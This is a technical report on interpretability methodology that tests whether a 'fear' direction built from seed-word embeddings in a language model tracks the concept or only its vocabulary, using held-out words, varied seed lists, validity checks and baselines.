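# Testing whether a seed-word direction tracks a concept rather than its keywords

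## How a direction is built from seed words

A large language model turns text into vectors (long lists of numbers) and uses them to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text. Much research on these models tries to find out what the vectors encode. Under the widely held linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as fear corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, so the further a vector extends in that direction, the more fear there is in the text or in what the model is about to write.

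Researchers mostly find such directions from labelled texts, either by subtracting average vectors (a contrast-pair direction) or by training a linear classifier (a linear probe). A seed-word direction takes less work and needs no texts. To build one, researchers choose a few seed words, which name the concept, and average the vectors that the model already stores for them.

A direction built from "fear" and its synonyms may respond to those words and little else. A passage about a woman counting the footsteps behind her on an empty street expresses fear without naming it. A direction that misses this passage but responds to "no fear of rain this weekend" detects the words rather than the concept. Telling whether a direction tracks the concept or only the words takes some care, partly because of how the direction is built. Fear will be the example throughout.

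### What the model stores for a word

Models process text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word is usually several. "fear", "Fear" and "fear" with a space in front are usually three different tokens. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) say in *Frame Representation Hypothesis* that a vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 300,000 tokens and a vector usually has 1,024 to 16,384 numbers.

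The embedding table is a matrix with one row per token, which the model uses as that token's starting vector. Each layer of the model then adds something to the vector, based partly on earlier tokens. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is an activation. For example, "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about robbery, but a few layers later the two activations differ.

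At the end, the model uses a second matrix, the unembedding table, which also has one row per token. It takes the dot product of the final activation with each row (multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products) to get that token's score, or logit, as a candidate for the next position. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. Some models use the same matrix for both tables.

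The projection score is meant to measure how strongly the concept is present in an activation h. It can be either the dot product h·d, where d is the direction, or the cosine, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. A text has one activation per token, so scoring a whole text also requires choosing whether to average over the tokens, take the highest score or use the last token. To steer a model with the same direction, researchers add a multiple of d to the residual stream while the model generates and observe how the output changes.

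### The recipe

Suppose the seeds are ten words: fear, afraid, scared, frightened, terrified, dread, panic, terror, horror and fright.

Each seed needs a single vector. For a one-token word, that is its row in the table. If the tokenizer splits "frightened" into "fright" and "ened", the simplest option is to average the two rows, but this gives half the weight to a suffix. Valois and colleagues, who work with unembedding rows, object that averaging also discards the order of the tokens. Google's Gemma 2 tokenizer splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit" and the Spanish "mitad" (half) into "mit" and "ad", so the two words get the same average. They instead keep a word's token vectors in order as a matrix, called a "frame", and average the frames. They need a way to handle split words because single-token words make up less than 1% of the entries in their multilingual dictionary for most models.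 With ten common English words the problem is smaller, and one can drop the seeds that split.

The next step is to average the seed vectors to get m_fear. Scaling each seed vector to length one first helps, because otherwise the longest ones dominate the average.

The next step is to subtract a background mean, b. The vectors in these models share a common offset from zero, so the average of any group of them consists largely of that offset. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, using activations on texts rather than table rows. They averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories and listed the tokens closest to each average. All three genres gave the same five tokens: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the mean activation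 on general training text, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

For table rows, the usual choice for b is the mean over the vocabulary, with every token counted once. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) does this with the unembedding table. Much of a 256,000-token vocabulary is word fragments, names, code and other scripts, so with a short seed list, subtracting this mean may leave a direction that partly represents "ordinary English word" and only partly fear. A background of ordinary English words, matched to the seeds in frequency and part of speech, would probably isolate fear better.

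The last choice is whether to set other categories against fear. Each category c gets its own average m_c and a weight w_c, positive or negative, and the direction is

d = Σ w_c (m_c − b), divided by its own length.

If fear is the only list, its weight is +1 and d is its centred average. If fear gets +1 and a list of calm words gets −1, d runs from calm to fear. One could instead give fear +1 and anger and sadness −½ each, to try to remove what unpleasant emotions have in common. Whenever the weights sum to zero, b cancels out of the formula, so the choice of background doesn't affect d. Valois and colleagues build their gender direction this way, subtracting the male average from the female average.

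Building directions from seed words predates language models. *Semantic projection* (2018) used older word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. It drew a line from "small" to "big" and ordered animals by where their vectors fell along it, then did the same from "safe" to "dangerous". The orderings predicted human judgments across many kinds of object. In psychology, the distributed dictionary representations of Garten and colleagues represent a concept by averaging the vectors of the words in its dictionary.

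*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers an explanation for why an average of word vectors would carry a concept. The explanation, developed on vectors from the older method word2vec, is that the arrangement of words into broad and fine categories follows from how often words appear near one another in text. If the ten fear words share a component because they appear in similar contexts, that component may represent fear, or it may represent the kinds of text they appear in, such as horror fiction and leaflets about panic attacks.

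### Why the seeds always score well

The natural first check is to score the seed words themselves and see that they come out high. They will, whatever the words are.

Take n seed vectors of length one, with the same cosine r between every pair. Their sum has squared length n + n(n−1)r, where the n comes from each vector's product with itself and the rest from the pairs. Any one seed has dot product 1 + (n−1)r with the sum. Dividing by the length of the sum gives the seed's cosine with the average:

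q = √((1 + (n−1)r) / n).

A word that is not on the list but has cosine r to every seed is as close to the seeds as they are to each other. Its dot product with their sum is nr, and its cosine with their average is r/q.

| Number of seeds | r | Cosine of a seed with the average | Cosine of an equally close unseen word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
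| 10 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |

With ten seeds and r = 0.3, "terror" scores 0.61 if it is on the list and 0.49 if it is not. The scores differ only because a listed word makes up a tenth of the average, so longer lists shrink the gap.

The last row shows that even ten unrelated words score 0.32 against their own average, so high scores on the seed words don't show that the words share a concept. In 2,048 dimensions, the width of the small Gemma-2B model, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.022. Ten unrelated words would therefore score about fourteen standard deviations above chance and pass a significance test.

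Valois and colleagues build concept averages from unembedding rows, then check them by projecting dictionary words onto the concepts those same words define. The words project positively, and random frames have projections near zero. Unrelated words would also project positively onto their own average, so the positive projections don't show that an average tracks a concept.

Negative weights make the problem worse. Suppose any two fear seeds have cosine 0.3 with each other, as do any two calm seeds, and every fear seed has cosine 0.2 with every calm seed because both lists are emotion words. A fear seed then has cosine 0.29 with the difference between the two averages, while an unseen fear word that is equally close to the seeds has cosine 0.17. The unseen word's score is 59% of the seed's, compared with 81% without the subtraction. Subtracting the calm list removes much of what fear words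 share but leaves what is specific to the particular seeds.

The 0.49 for unseen fear words is informative only when compared with the scores of unseen words unrelated to fear. If nobody has subtracted the background, and the common offset gives any two rows in the table a cosine of 0.3, then "Tuesday" also scores 0.49 on fear.

### Holding words out

To test whether a direction captures more than its seed words, researchers can build it from some of the words and score it on the rest. Park and colleagues did this on a large scale with the unembedding table of Gemma-2B. They took categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges English words in a hierarchy (dog under mammal, mammal under animal), and kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For each category, they fitted a vector to 70% of the words, then projected the other 30% and some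 random words onto it.

They first "whiten" the table by subtracting the mean and rescaling so that the vocabulary as a whole spreads equally in every direction. They then build each category's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, multiplying the category's mean by a (pseudo-)inverse of the category's own covariance matrix. This plays down the directions in which the category's words differ. If the words varied equally in all directions, the method would reduce to the plain average.

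They scale the projections so that a word with the attribute should score 1 and a word without it 0. Held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. As a control, they shuffled the table's rows so that each word got another word's vector, and the held-out words' scores dropped to near 0. The formula makes the training words' mean score exactly 1 whether or not the rows are shuffled, so only the held-out words are informative. Their scores show that the categories have a common component in the table, shared by words that weren't used to find it.

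That result partly carries over to fear. Park and colleagues added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms to their word sets, and they don't mention keeping forms of the same word together when they split the sets. A random split can therefore train on "dog" and test on "Dogs", which is nearly the same word. For fear, "frightened", "frightening" and "fright" should all go on the same side of the split. The required list of 50 words is also much longer than ten, so the result is weak evidence about short seed lists.

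The theory behind these vectors also doesn't fit a concept like fear, which comes in degrees. In that theory, a perfect representation gives every word with the attribute the same score, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". That works for animals, but for fear we would want "terrified" to score higher than "uneasy".

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges another of Park and colleagues' results. Besides the held-out test, they had reported a geometry in which, for instance, the vector for animal is at right angles to the difference between mammal and animal. The post reports that rerunning their code on emotion words and on five nonsense categories of roughly a hundred random objects each gave much the same right angles, even with a random, untrained table. Whitening pushes word vectors towards right angles with one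 another, and in 2,048 dimensions most of them are nearly at right angles already.

A reply quoted from the discussion of *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, apparently from Park's own team, describes a further control. When they estimated each category from a separately drawn subset of its words, the right angles remained in the real table but disappeared in the shuffled one. So the geometry is probably not all artefact, but right angles alone are weak evidence. The critique does not address the held-out-word test, which is the part that matters for seed words. There is no reason to expect a nonsense category to pass that test, because its held-out words have nothing in common with its training words.

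In the post, words for joy scored around zero on the sadness axis after whitening, not below it as one would expect of an opposite. A fear direction built from fear words alone may likewise give calm words and kitchen words the same score. Making calm count against fear requires giving calm words a negative weight, which has the drawback worked out above.

### Changing the seeds

A direction can pass a test on held-out words and still depend heavily on who wrote the seed list. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) examined this problem in studies of social bias, which use seed words to define categories such as "female" or "unpleasant". They collected 178 seed sets from 18 well-cited papers. Seven of the papers reused seeds from earlier work, and in many cases nobody had explained the choice of seeds.

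In one experiment, Antoniak and Mimno imagine a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained word2vec models on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography. They then averaged the vectors for each of several published lists of female words and measured how close each average was to the average for a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave roughly the same result for romance, but their results for history and biography varied widely enough to change the scholar's conclusion. One list included "woman", "girl" and "mother", while another included "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite". The experiment used static word vectors rather than a language model's tables, but Antoniak and Mimno expect the problem to carry over to models that take account of context.

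Some of the faults came from the seed words themselves. The "unpleasant" list included "cancer" and "jail", which may appear more often around some groups of people than others for reasons unrelated to prejudice. The words' frequency, their part of speech and how they were paired across two lists also changed the results. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), a reproduction study that had to write the code from scratch, re-tested the instability attributed to the choice, pairing and similarity of seeds. The fear list has the same weakness, because "panic" also appears in writing about bank runs, "horror" in writing about cinema and "terror" in writing about counter-terrorism policy.

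Antoniak and Mimno recommend comparing alternative seed sets, which is easy to do for a seed-word direction. For example, thirty fear words can be split at random into three lists of ten, and the directions built from each list compared. If every pair of seed vectors has the same cosine r, the directions from two separate lists of n seeds have cosine nr/(1 + (n−1)r). Psychologists use the same formula, called Spearman–Brown, for the reliability of a questionnaire with n items. For ten seeds, it gives 0.81 when r = 0.3 and 0.53 when r = 0.1. The lists must not overlap, because shared words raise the agreement. Lists of unrelated words should also be compared in the same way, because if r = 0.3 comes from an offset common to all the word vectors that was never subtracted, a fear list will also have cosine 0.81 with a list of kitchen utensils.

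Scoring the same texts with each direction and comparing the rankings is even more useful. If the ranking changes with which seed words are drawn, a result from any single list partly reflects the choice of words. A stable ranking is more encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the direction tracks the concept, since thirty fear words could consistently produce a direction that follows vocabulary.

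### Rows from the ends, scores from the middle

The direction is built from words but is meant to score texts. The word vectors come from the embedding table at the bottom of the model or the unembedding table at the top, while researchers usually compute scores at layers in between.

We can work out what the score means at the two ends of the model. Before the first layer, the activation is the token's own row in the embedding table, perhaps with some information about position. A direction built from that table measures how close that one token is to the seeds, so "footsteps" gets the same score in a ghost story and in a dance manual. Here the direction can only be a lexical proxy, meaning that its score depends on certain words whether or not the text expresses the concept.

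The dot product of the final activation with the average of the seeds' unembedding rows equals the average of the seeds' logits, provided the activation is taken after the model's last rescaling and the rows keep their stored lengths. After the background is subtracted, the score is how far the fear words' average logit for the next token exceeds that of an average token. Steering by adding αd to the final activation changes each token's logit by α times the dot product of d with that token's row, so the change is the same in every text. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, show something similar for a trained vector: adding it to the final activation works much like a fixed bonus or penalty on each word.

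A direction built from the unembedding table reflects the words a model expects next, whether or not they appear in the text. The passage about the woman with footsteps behind her may well make "terrified" more likely without using the word, so the direction could pick up some fear in a text that never names it. Its score could also stay low on a frightening passage if the next word is almost certain to be "the".

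Whether the direction can do better than either of these depends on the middle layers, where neither table is guaranteed to give a direction that tracks the concept. The activations have the same number of dimensions as the tables' rows, so the dot product can always be computed, but the model need not represent fear at layer 20 along the same direction as its fear words in either table. Park and colleagues note that their whitening technique works only for the final layer and that the geometry of the internal layers remains an open question.

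A seed-word direction that gives the footsteps passage a low score at layer 20 may therefore be a lexical proxy, or it may be a good direction for another layer. One can partly separate these explanations by first using the direction to score, at every layer, sentences that openly say someone is afraid and neutral sentences of the same kind. If the two sets get similar scores at a layer, the direction tracks neither fear nor fear words there, and a low score for the footsteps passage at that layer is not evidence that the direction is a lexical proxy.

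## What it means to track a concept and not its words

A score from a seed-word direction may reflect a concept or only its words, and the same is true of a linear probe. Keeman (2026) points out in *AIPsy-Affect* that a probe separating "I am furious" from a neutral sentence may have detected anger or only the word "furious".

A direction might also respond to related words, to a topic, or to the words the model is about to produce, and any of these could give the passage about the footsteps a high score.

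### Five accounts of the score

According to the seed-token account, the score rises only where a seed word appears. The account is false if texts that express fear without using any seed words score reliably higher than other texts without seed words.

Another test is to look at which tokens score highest. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) does this for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to split activations into many parts. The paper's "input score" is the fraction of a feature's most activating tokens that are also among the tokens the feature points towards in the unembedding table. For a seed-word direction, the equivalent is how often the highest-scoring token is a seed.

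Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, ran a similar check on directions for 171 emotions in Google's Gemma 2 27B. Each direction was the mean activation on stories about one emotion minus the mean over all the emotions, so it wasn't built from seed words. Of the 3,420 highest-scoring documents, 148 contained the emotion's own word, and the score peaked on that word in only 9 of those. The seed-token account therefore fits those directions poorly, but it could still be right for a direction built from the emotion words themselves.

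On the word-family account, the score depends on how many words related to the seeds a text contains, such as "scary", "trembling" or "nightmare", regardless of how the text uses them. This account predicts high scores on held-out fear words. The account is false if the score depends on how the words fit together. "She was afraid, not calm" and "She was calm, not afraid" contain the same words, so the account predicts nearly the same average score for both.

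The topic account holds that the score tracks subjects in which fear often comes up, such as horror, war and medical emergencies, and that no single word matters much. This account is false if the score separates fearful from fearless passages on the same subject. For example, one could compare a passage about a caver who panics in a narrow tunnel with one about a bored guide who crawls through the same tunnel every week.

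According to the next-word account, the score follows how strongly the model predicts a fear word as the next word. For a direction taken from the unembedding table, this is true by algebra at the final layer but may not hold at a middle layer. Testing the account requires a fixed list of fear words. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) builds lists of this kind from the tokens that occur in completions about a concept and never in neutral completions, to capture "the verbalized aspect of a concept". The prompt "The opposite of courage is" makes "fear" a likely next word although nobody is afraid. The next-word account is false if the score stays low on that prompt but stays high in a frightening passage where the next word must be "the".

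If the direction tracks the concept of fear, its score depends on whether a text expresses fear, however the text is worded. The direction does not track the concept if rewording a text changes the score a lot while the fear stays the same, or if the score stays the same when the fear is removed but the keywords remain.

A direction that fits the seed-token, word-family or next-word account is a lexical proxy. A topic direction doesn't have to depend on particular words, but it still doesn't track fear.

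A direction that tracks a word family, a topic or likely next words can look as if it tracks a concept, because writers who describe fear without naming it still choose words and subjects that go with fear. Another of Hollowell's experiments shows how much information about emotion these choices can contain. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the 205,200 stories, and in a hand-checked sample of 300, none contained the name of its own emotion. Hollowell averaged the stories' token embeddings from Gemma's embedding table, without running any of Gemma's layers, and built emotion directions from these averages. The directions for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.96. The main axis of variation among all the directions correlated at 0.48 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with 0.72 for directions from layer 31 of 46.

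These averages ignore word order and context, yet they capture much of how emotions relate to one another. A high score on texts without the seed words is therefore evidence against the seed-token account, but it may not rule out the other four.

### Six hard sentences

The accounts make different predictions for texts that involve fear without using its vocabulary, or the reverse. The table shows roughly what each account predicts for the average score over a text's tokens, given the ten fear seeds.

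| Text | Seed tokens | Word family | Topic | Next words | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was not afraid. | high | high | middling | unclear | low |
| Fear has four letters. | high | high | low | low | low |
| I'm afraid we're closed. | high | high | low | low | low |
| She counted the footsteps behind her on the empty street. | low | middling | high | high | high |
| Her brother was terrified of the dog she was stroking. | high | high | middling | middling | depends on whose fear counts |
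| Slasher and zombie films, A to Z, with running times. | low | high | high | high | low |

A direction that follows topic would score the footsteps, the four letters and the closed shop correctly, but not the film catalogue. Without texts like the catalogue in the test set, we could mistake a topic direction for one that tracks fear. If the catalogue also used the word "horror", which is one of the seeds, the topic and seed-token accounts would both predict a high score.

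For "She was not afraid" to score low, the model must have combined "not" with "afraid" by the layer being tested. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this step with factual prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Six open models preferred the correct answer on 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, compared with 92% to 97% of the positive ones. Yet adding the negation shifted their preference towards the correct answer at least 95% of the time. The models were processing the "not", but later layers often overrode its effect.

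In the two models that Zhou and colleagues examined closely, attention (the mechanism that moves information between token positions) first carries "not" to the position of the negated word. Middle layers then build a representation of the whole negated phrase and, to a lesser extent, suppress the negated concept. If the same holds for emotions, a high score at "afraid" in an early layer may only mean that the model hasn't yet applied the "not". Even once the model has applied it, a direction that tracks fear might keep part of its score. Similarly, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found that linear probes could still detect a concept when the prompt included an instruction not to mention it.

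A denial of fear can also express fear. A child who keeps saying "I'm not afraid" on the cellar stairs probably is afraid, so the test needs denials that readers would believe.

The sentence "Fear has four letters" mentions the word "fear" without using it. Philosophers have long drawn this distinction, and Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues tested whether language models could draw it in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024). Their texts included replies that quoted a hateful or false statement to rebut it. GPT-4, which did best overall, misclassified the quotation as the replier's own view in 20% of the hate-speech cases and 23% of the misinformation cases. These results come from an older model's answers to a prompt, which may not match what its activations encode.

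A classifier can spot some mentions from the surrounding words without tracking the concept. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) pairs Hindi-English sentences that use a slur with sentences that condemn it, and masks the slur in both. The best of its word-based classifiers still handled about four in five pairs consistently, using cues such as the Hindi for "wrong". A trained probe could learn such cues, but a seed-word direction has no training texts to learn them from. A low score on a mention is therefore somewhat better evidence that a seed-word direction tracks the concept than that a probe does.

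The word "afraid" doesn't express fear in "I'm afraid we're closed", which makes the sentence a cleaner test than a denial of fear. But these models process text from left to right, so the activation at "afraid" is the same at every layer as in "I'm afraid of dogs", and no direction could tell the two apart at that token. Even a perfect fear direction could therefore fail the test if researchers score each text by its highest-scoring token. They can instead average over the later tokens, or make the meaning clear beforehand with a sentence such as "The shopkeeper shook his head."

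### Whose fear counts

The right score for the sentence about the brother and the dog depends on what "fear" refers to. It could be fear anywhere in the text, a particular character's fear, or the narrator's. Here the brother is afraid, his sister isn't, and the narrator's feelings are unknown.

Wegge, Troiano and colleagues (2022), in *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction*, measured how much ordinary text classifiers improve when they predict each person's emotions separately. They used 720 short descriptions of events, with separate emotion labels for the writer and for everyone else involved. A classifier given the person whose emotion to predict reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 64 out of 100, while one that assigned everyone in a text the same emotions reached 53. For fear, the gap was only 3 points, 61 against 58, on a test set of 108 texts.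 Wegge and colleagues suggest that the people in an event often share their fear. If so, a typical collection of fear texts won't show whose fear a direction follows, so the test needs texts in which one person is afraid and another is not.

Readers have to infer that the woman in the footsteps sentence is afraid, and they can be wrong. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) describes a writer who reported, "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt". Most readers took this as sad, but the writer had felt proud. Similarly, the woman could be a private detective calmly counting footsteps. Several readers should therefore label such texts, and texts on which they disagree are poor tests of a direction.

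In the rest of this report, a text expresses fear if most readers would take it to present the narrator or a character as afraid, whether or not it names the feeling. By this definition, the brother's sentence should score high. A test of whether the speaker is afraid would need a narrower definition, under which that high score would be an error.

The definition also has to specify what fear is contrasted with. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built contrast-pair directions for 1,036 concepts. They treated each concept and its opposite as a single unit, because the same concept can give different directions when paired with different opposites. In a seed-word direction, the negatively weighted words set the opposite. A fear-minus-calm direction may give "She was furious" a fairly high score without being wrong, because anger isn't calm, but a fear-minus-anger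 direction should give it a low one.

### If meaning comes from word patterns

This distinction assumes that a concept can be separated from its words, and there are reasons to doubt that it can. A text-only language model learns about fear from which words occur near which others, so whatever it encodes about fear is already a summary of word patterns. "It only responds to word patterns" would then be true of every direction in the model, including the best possible direction for fear.

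Some concepts are also partly a matter of wording. Saying "I apologise" is itself an apology. Legal register is a way of writing, so rewriting a lease in plain English can remove the register while keeping every obligation.

Even some properties of meaning coincide with a class of words. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" can be true while "She wants to meet the first person in space" is false, if she doesn't know they are the same person. If "met" replaces "wants to meet", the sentences must be both true or both false. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tests whether models encode this difference. In its sentence pairs, swapping one expression for the other can affect the truth of the sentence exactly when the main verb belongs to the class that includes "want" and "believe". A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the verb, as the paper acknowledges,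 so these pairs alone can't show whether it detected the difference in meaning.

A model's knowledge does come from word patterns, as the objection says, but the model can still compute something that depends on how the words fit together. Hollowell's averages of embedding rows give some evidence of this. They captured much of how pleasant or unpleasant emotions are, but little of how agitated or calm they are. Their correlation with human ratings of agitation was 0.18, compared with 0.67 at layer 31, so the layers seem to add something that the words alone don't supply. Hollowell is cautious about the 0.67 because it holds only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions included.

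A score can depend partly on a text's words and partly on what the text expresses, so tracking a concept should be judged as a matter of degree, by how much the score depends on each.

### A graded standard

The standard has two parts. The score should survive changes of wording that keep the fear, and it should fall under changes that remove the fear but keep the words. One way to put numbers on this uses the mean scores of four sets of texts:

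- F: texts that express fear and contain seed words
- K: rewordings of those texts that keep the fear and drop the seed words
- R: versions that keep the seed words but no longer express fear
- N: neutral texts with neither

Survival is then (K − N) / (F − N), and the fall is (F − R) / (F − N).

Suppose the means are 0.30 for F, 0.22 for K, 0.26 for R and 0.10 for N. Survival is 0.6 and the fall is 0.2, so most of the score remains without the seed words, but it barely drops when the fear is removed. A direction that follows only the seed tokens would get about 0 on both measures, and one that tracks fear would get about 1 on both. A topic direction would get high survival and almost no fall, as long as the texts in R stay on the same topic. Averaging the two numbers would hide this pattern. If F is barely above N, neither ratio is very informative.

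A similar distinction has been tested with names. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the activations of five models separate different people or places that share a name, and how well they group different names for the same one. Scores on two measures similar to precision and recall ranged from 0.66 to 0.9. These scores are better read as degrees of tracking than as evidence that a model tracks only names or ignores them.

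Some rewordings also change the text more than others. Replacing "afraid" with "spooked" is a small change, and replacing it with a description of someone checking the lock three times is a large one. Measuring how well the direction still detects the concept at each size of change is more informative than a single average, because a direction that tracks a family of related words should do well on synonyms and worse on descriptions.

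Apology and legal register survive fewer rewordings than fear does, but a sentence can still contain their keywords without expressing the concept. "Apologise to your sister!" contains an apology word but isn't an apology, and "My landlord says I have to indemnify him, whatever that means" contains a legal term but isn't in legal register. A direction for either concept can reasonably depend on wording more than a fear direction does, but it should still distinguish these sentences from real apologies and legal language.

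### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because nobody can observe traits such as honesty directly. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed two requirements for a measure. It has convergent validity if it agrees with measures of the same trait that use different methods, and discriminant validity if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of other traits. To test for both, they measure each of several traits in several ways and compare all the correlations.

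One of their examples, from 1934, shows why both are necessary. Schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty and other traits, and a word-association test measured the same traits. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the word-association scores for courtesy. The ratings seem to have reflected the method, perhaps a general impression of each child, much more than the trait.

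Campbell and Fiske also distinguish validity from reliability, which is agreement between very similar measures. Agreement between fear directions built from separate seed lists shows only reliability, because every list goes through the same table and the same formula. Convergent validity would require the score to agree across texts that convey fear in different ways, or with directions built without seed words.

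A fear direction has discriminant validity if it responds to fear and not to what usually accompanies it, such as anger, unpleasantness in general, the horror genre and vivid writing. Keeman's test set includes vivid passages with no human stakes, such as one about a lathe cutting brass, to catch measures that respond to rich description. Hollowell's directions fail at a finer distinction, between one fear-related emotion and another. The lists of the 20 highest-scoring passages for sixteen such emotions had 320 entries in all, but only 72 distinct peaks. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages. Hollowell describes the whole group as acting like "a single racing-heart detector". Such a detector might be adequate for fear in general, provided it doesn't also respond to hearts racing from running or love, but it wouldn't support a claim to have found a separate direction for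 dread.

The acceptable correlation with other concepts depends on the concept. Fear and sadness often occur in the same texts, so even perfect measures of the two would correlate. Campbell and Fiske therefore compare correlations with one another rather than with zero. To test a fear direction built from seed words, one could score the same texts with that direction, an anger direction also built from seed words, and a fear direction built from labelled texts. If the scores from the two seed-word directions correlate more strongly than the scores from the two fear directions, they probably reflect the method more than fear.

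Campbell and Fiske add that whether something counts as trait or method depends on what the tester wants to measure. Someone measuring fear wants to exclude the effects of wording, but wording is most of the trait when the tester is measuring legal register.

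## Texts that express the concept without the seed words

If a direction tracks fear, it should keep most of its score without the seed words. Measuring this requires a few hundred passages like the one about the footsteps. Most labelled collections of emotional text don't contain enough of them, because their texts tend to name the emotion. For example, Aman and Szpakowicz collected blog posts by searching for emotion words, using "afraid", "scared" and "panic" for fear. All three are among the ten seeds used here, so a fear direction could do well on those posts even if it tracked only its seed words.

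### Writing the texts

A keyword-free set starts with a list of banned words and phrases: the seeds, their inflections and relatives ("feared", "fearful", "scary"), their synonyms, and stock phrases such as "her blood ran cold". The list also has to cover parts of words. If the tokenizer splits "frightened" into "fright" and "ened", the seed-word direction includes the row for "ened", so any other word containing that token may raise the score a little. A search for whole words would miss such words, so the check has to compare tokens.

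The most useful entries for the list come from ranking the whole vocabulary by cosine similarity with d, which takes seconds. The top few hundred tokens should go on the list, even those a thesaurus wouldn't include. If "horror" and "panic" are among the seeds, these tokens might be words like "zombie" and "stampede".

Even a long list of excluded words leaves thousands that are slightly closer to fear than average, perhaps "dark", "behind" and "alone". Suppose that each token's dot product with d has standard deviation σ, and that fearful texts raise the average token by 0.2σ, too little to notice in any one word. The average over 80 independent tokens has a standard deviation of σ/√80, about 0.11σ, so the means of the fearful and neutral texts are about 1.8 standard deviations apart. That gives an AUROC (the probability that a random fearful text scores above a random neutral one) of about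 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A direction can therefore separate keyword-free texts very well by adding up small differences between single words.

To limit this, each fearful text needs a neutral twin that reuses as many of its words as possible. The twin of the footsteps passage might describe a surveyor who counts her own footsteps along the same empty street to measure its length.

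To test whether the direction tracks topic rather than fear, the set should also include both fearful and neutral texts about each of several topics, such as caves, hospitals and bank accounts. Removing the danger from a text tends to make it duller, so the set also needs some vivid neutral passages. Without them, a direction that responds to lively description could pass the test.

Researchers should fix the direction, the layer and the way of combining token scores before they score any of these texts. A model with 32 layers and three ways of combining scores allows 96 versions of the test. With 24 fearful and 24 neutral texts, the AUROC of a direction unrelated to fear has a standard deviation of 0.08 around 0.5, so the best of 96 independent tries would average about 0.71. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real inflation is smaller but not zero. Researchers can choose the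 layer using sentences that openly say someone is afraid. They can also use those sentences to set a threshold, which matters if they claim that the direction detects fear in a text rather than only ranking texts by it.

### Two baselines

A good AUROC on such a set means little until we know how well a classifier would do using vocabulary alone. One baseline is a word-count classifier, which represents each text by how often each word occurs, scales down the counts of words that occur in most texts (TF-IDF), and learns one weight per word from labelled examples.

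The classifier should train and test on the same data splits as any probe it is compared with. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) follows this rule for probes that detect unsafe prompts and tries four versions of the baseline: single words, single words plus pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. The character version did best, so a baseline that only counted whole words would have been too easy to beat.

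The accuracy of word counts depends heavily on the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), they reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. On sentiment they reached only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that used activations, because word counts misclassify phrases like "not bad". Word counts can also generalize poorly to new data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-count classifier trained on synthetic conversations did much worse than an activation probe on the evaluation sets.

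If a word-count classifier does well on a fear set, a few telltale words probably separate the fearful texts from the neutral ones, and the set needs rewriting. A score near chance rules out such an easy giveaway, but the direction could still be tracking a family of related words, because the classifier treats "trembling" and "shaking" as unrelated and can't learn much about either from 200 short texts.

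The other baseline deals with the word-family account directly. It applies the same direction to the text's uncontextualised token embeddings, meaning the tokens' rows in the table before any layer has processed them:

baseline score = (1/T) Σ eᵢ·d,

where T is the number of tokens and eᵢ is the row for token i. This needs no training. If d comes from the unembedding table, the rows should come from that table too. The result is the score the text would get if only its vocabulary counted, with no effect of word order or context.

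For a direction built from the embedding table there is a neat way to use this. An activation is the token's original row plus everything the layers have added (and, in some models, position information), so its dot product with d splits the same way:

hᵢ·d = eᵢ·d + (hᵢ − eᵢ)·d.

The score at layer 20 therefore includes the baseline score. If the rest of the score has an AUROC near 0.5 on its own, the layers have added nothing useful along this direction. In models that multiply the rows by a constant before the first layer, eᵢ has to include that constant.

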